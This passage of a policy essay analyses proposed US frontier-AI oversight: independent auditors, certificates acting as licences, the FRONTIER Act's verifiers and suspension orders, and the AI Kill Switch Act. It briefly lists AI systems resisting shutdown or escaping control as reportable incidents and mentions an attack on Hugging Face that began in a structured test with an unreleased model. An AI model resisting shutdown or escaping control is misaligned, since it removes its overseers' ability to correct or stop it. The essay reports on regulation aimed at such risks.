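Independence also depends on who pays the assessor. At present, the director of the NSA both sets the classified standard for the hacking tests under the June order and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes bringing in research centres that the government already funds, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. Their contracts restrict other work, so they don't rely on the developers' money. Such centres are neither slow agencies nor nimble private firms, so they also weaken Ball's contrast between the two.

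Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight needs both real independence and records made at the time of the events. An independent auditor who visits in December can reconstruct what an agent did in June only if the company kept the logs. The FRONTIER Act would make the largest developers keep assessment reports and the supporting material for five years. This would preserve the auditor's evidence, but it is not the same as keeping a running record of what the models did.

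### When a certificate becomes a licence

Ball writes that losing a certificate could be made very costly even if no law required one. Large companies would avoid uncertified developers, insurers would turn them away, and the government might refuse to buy from them. A developer that earned 70% of its revenue from customers who insist on a certificate could still lawfully release whatever it liked without one, but it would have to survive on the remaining 30%. If its costs were higher than that, it would need the certificate to stay in business, even though certification was legally voluntary.

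Even then, Ball's certificate would not be a deployment gate, because a private auditor would certify the company rather than each model. A certified developer could release a new model without asking anyone. That would change if auditors withdrew certificates from companies that did not submit each model before release, and if officials could set the auditors' requirements. A certificate that every large customer required would then work as a licence, even if the statute did not call it one.

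Officials would have some means of putting pressure on auditors. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would have to revoke an auditor's licence if models the auditor had verified failed to meet the required standard, unless the auditor had spotted the failure and recommended an adequate remedy. An auditor that approved a model officials disliked would therefore be risking its business. But the developer pays the auditor and can look for a more lenient one. It is hard to predict which pressure would be stronger, and this might differ between a quiet year and a week like the one in which Commerce acted against Fable.

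Ball, a prominent critic of the June restrictions, is willing to consider licensing companies, provided that the rules are clear and private experts apply them. He says governments could require the largest developers to hold certificates "in order to participate in the AI field". They would not need a separate licence for each model.

### From registering auditors to stopping a model

American laws and bills now cover most of the range between requiring information from developers and requiring approval before release. The table lists them from least to most intrusive for developers. It shows the California bills as introduced in 2025.

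| Law or bill | Main requirement | What can follow from a bad finding |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 1405 | AI auditors register with the state and follow rules of conduct | Nothing new for the developer |
| California SB 813 | None; a developer may seek a certificate from an approved private body | The developer loses some protection in lawsuits |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers undergo independent audits | Pressure on the developer to follow its own framework |
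| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Developers keep the ability to slow or shut down their systems | After an incident, an order to do so |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Disclosure, annual audits and, for the largest developers, licensed verifiers | If catastrophe is imminent, an order to suspend the model |

The audit requirement is the main difference between the Illinois law and those of California and New York, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. The FRONTIER Act would go much further. It covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own frameworks. Those with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also need a licensed verifier to judge, at least every six months, whether their precautions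 are good enough.

A model is "good enough" if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. This is almost exactly the calculation that Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can perform reliably. A verifier would have to attest to an answer twice a year, and two competent verifiers might well reach opposite conclusions. The bill's threshold is also weak, because the government could raise it from 10²⁶ operations but not lower it. MIRI's treaty drafters cite a threefold yearly gain in efficiency. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations now would need about a ninth of that in two years and fall outside the law.

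If the verifier found a weakness, the developer would have 14 days to explain what it had done or would do about it. The verifier would then give its opinion on whether that was adequate. The bill would penalise a company up to $1 million a day for denying access or failing to respond, but it sets no separate penalty for leaving the weakness in place. Fathom (2026) welcomed the bill but called the lack of such a penalty the main thing to improve, because it wants the government to be able to press companies to fix weaknesses early.

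Stronger powers would apply only when a catastrophe is imminent. The verifier would have 72 hours to alert the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says that a provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Defying an order would cost up to $10 million a day.

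This is a power to stop a release, but it isn't pre-approval, because a developer that hears nothing may go ahead. It would also have given Anthropic the written reasons and the hearing it lacked in June. The bill would make these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That might not have prevented the Fable directive, since Commerce could have given a different reason, such as keeping technology from foreigners. The time limits are also generous. A provisional order followed by a single final one could last 135 days, compared with 18 days in the Fable case.

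Despite its name, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is further from requiring approval before release. It covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at market prices, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days to write rules requiring these companies to keep a working way to shut the systems down and to report serious incidents within 15 days. These include resisting a shutdown, escaping control, or unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage.

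Once the department determined that an incident had happened, it could order the company to slow, restrict or shut down the system. Ordinary violations would carry penalties of up to $2 million a day, and defying an order up to $20 million a day. At the higher rate, a company at the revenue threshold would lose a year's income from the system in 25 days. The company could appeal, but the order would stay in force during the appeal, which would fail if the department did not answer within five days.

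The bill responded to the attack on Hugging Face but might not have covered it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents inside structured tests, and that the attack began in one, with an unreleased model. A shutdown order would also have little effect on open-weight models. The FRONTIER Act seems better suited to a case like the Hugging Face attack, because it counts any loss of control over a frontier model as a reportable incident, whether or not anyone is hurt.

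None of these measures makes a developer wait for permission before every release. Of the plans in Congress described so far, only the Sanders and Casar pause bill does that.

### After the November elections

The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). From January, they can choose which bills get hearings and votes. Any audit law will still need Republican support, because the Democrats are short of the 60 votes that most bills need in the Senate and well short of the two thirds in each house needed to override a veto by President Trump.

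The clearest change so far concerns the states. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing new duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Ted Lieu was one of the Democrats who said in June that the draft from which the bill grew "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". House Democrats have since elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post. On 19 November Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic author, published an outline of a version that would override only weaker state laws and keep stricter ones, so a state could require tougher audits than Congress did.

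The new version would also expand incident reporting and require audits of AI that helps build its successors. Jay Obernolte, the bill's Republican author, had not agreed to the changes by the end of November, and the bill may go forward without him. Without him, it would be more demanding and, with this president, perhaps less likely to become law. Lieu wants the Kill Switch Act passed before the new Congress meets on 3 January. He is also drafting his own bill on testing, audits and disclosure.

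Pressure for stronger powers has grown outside Congress as well. Lau and colleagues report that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to be able to halt the deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks. Democrats gained six governorships and will hold 30, so states may act before the federal government does. The administration's Super Intelligence Force, which Trump created in October, has until about 1 February to report on AI's risks and opportunities, based on the 120-day deadline that Crowell & Moring mention.

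### What opponents of pre-approval accept

Narayanan and Kapoor accept publication, compulsory incident reporting and independent audits, and accept liability with reservations. Buterin puts liability first and also supports transparency rules. He would presumably dislike a certificate that only large companies could afford, because it would divide developers much as a licence does.

Ball accepts the most. His plan uses disclosure, protection from lawsuits, insurance, government purchasing and audits, and he is open to making the certificate compulsory. He says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signalled support for the general idea of outside verification, though not for every part of his version. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) quotes a similar assessment from Representative Sam Liccardo, a Silicon Valley Democrat, who said that both the large developers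 and safety advocates already support disclosure and third-party audits. David Sacks is warier, and warned in June that overzealous testing could slow deployment regardless of who ran it.

There is much less agreement on emergency orders. Anthropic accepts that a statute could let the government block unsafe releases through a fair process. Narayanan and Kapoor have not endorsed such a power. By their criteria, though, an order under the FRONTIER Act would be less extraordinary than the Fable directive, because Congress would have authorised it and a court could review it. The order would still restrict a developer before any harm had occurred.

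Some substitutes for the power to block a release need a new law, and audits have the widest support among these. The American centre could start publishing its assessments again without a new law, because the officials who told it to stop could reverse that instruction.
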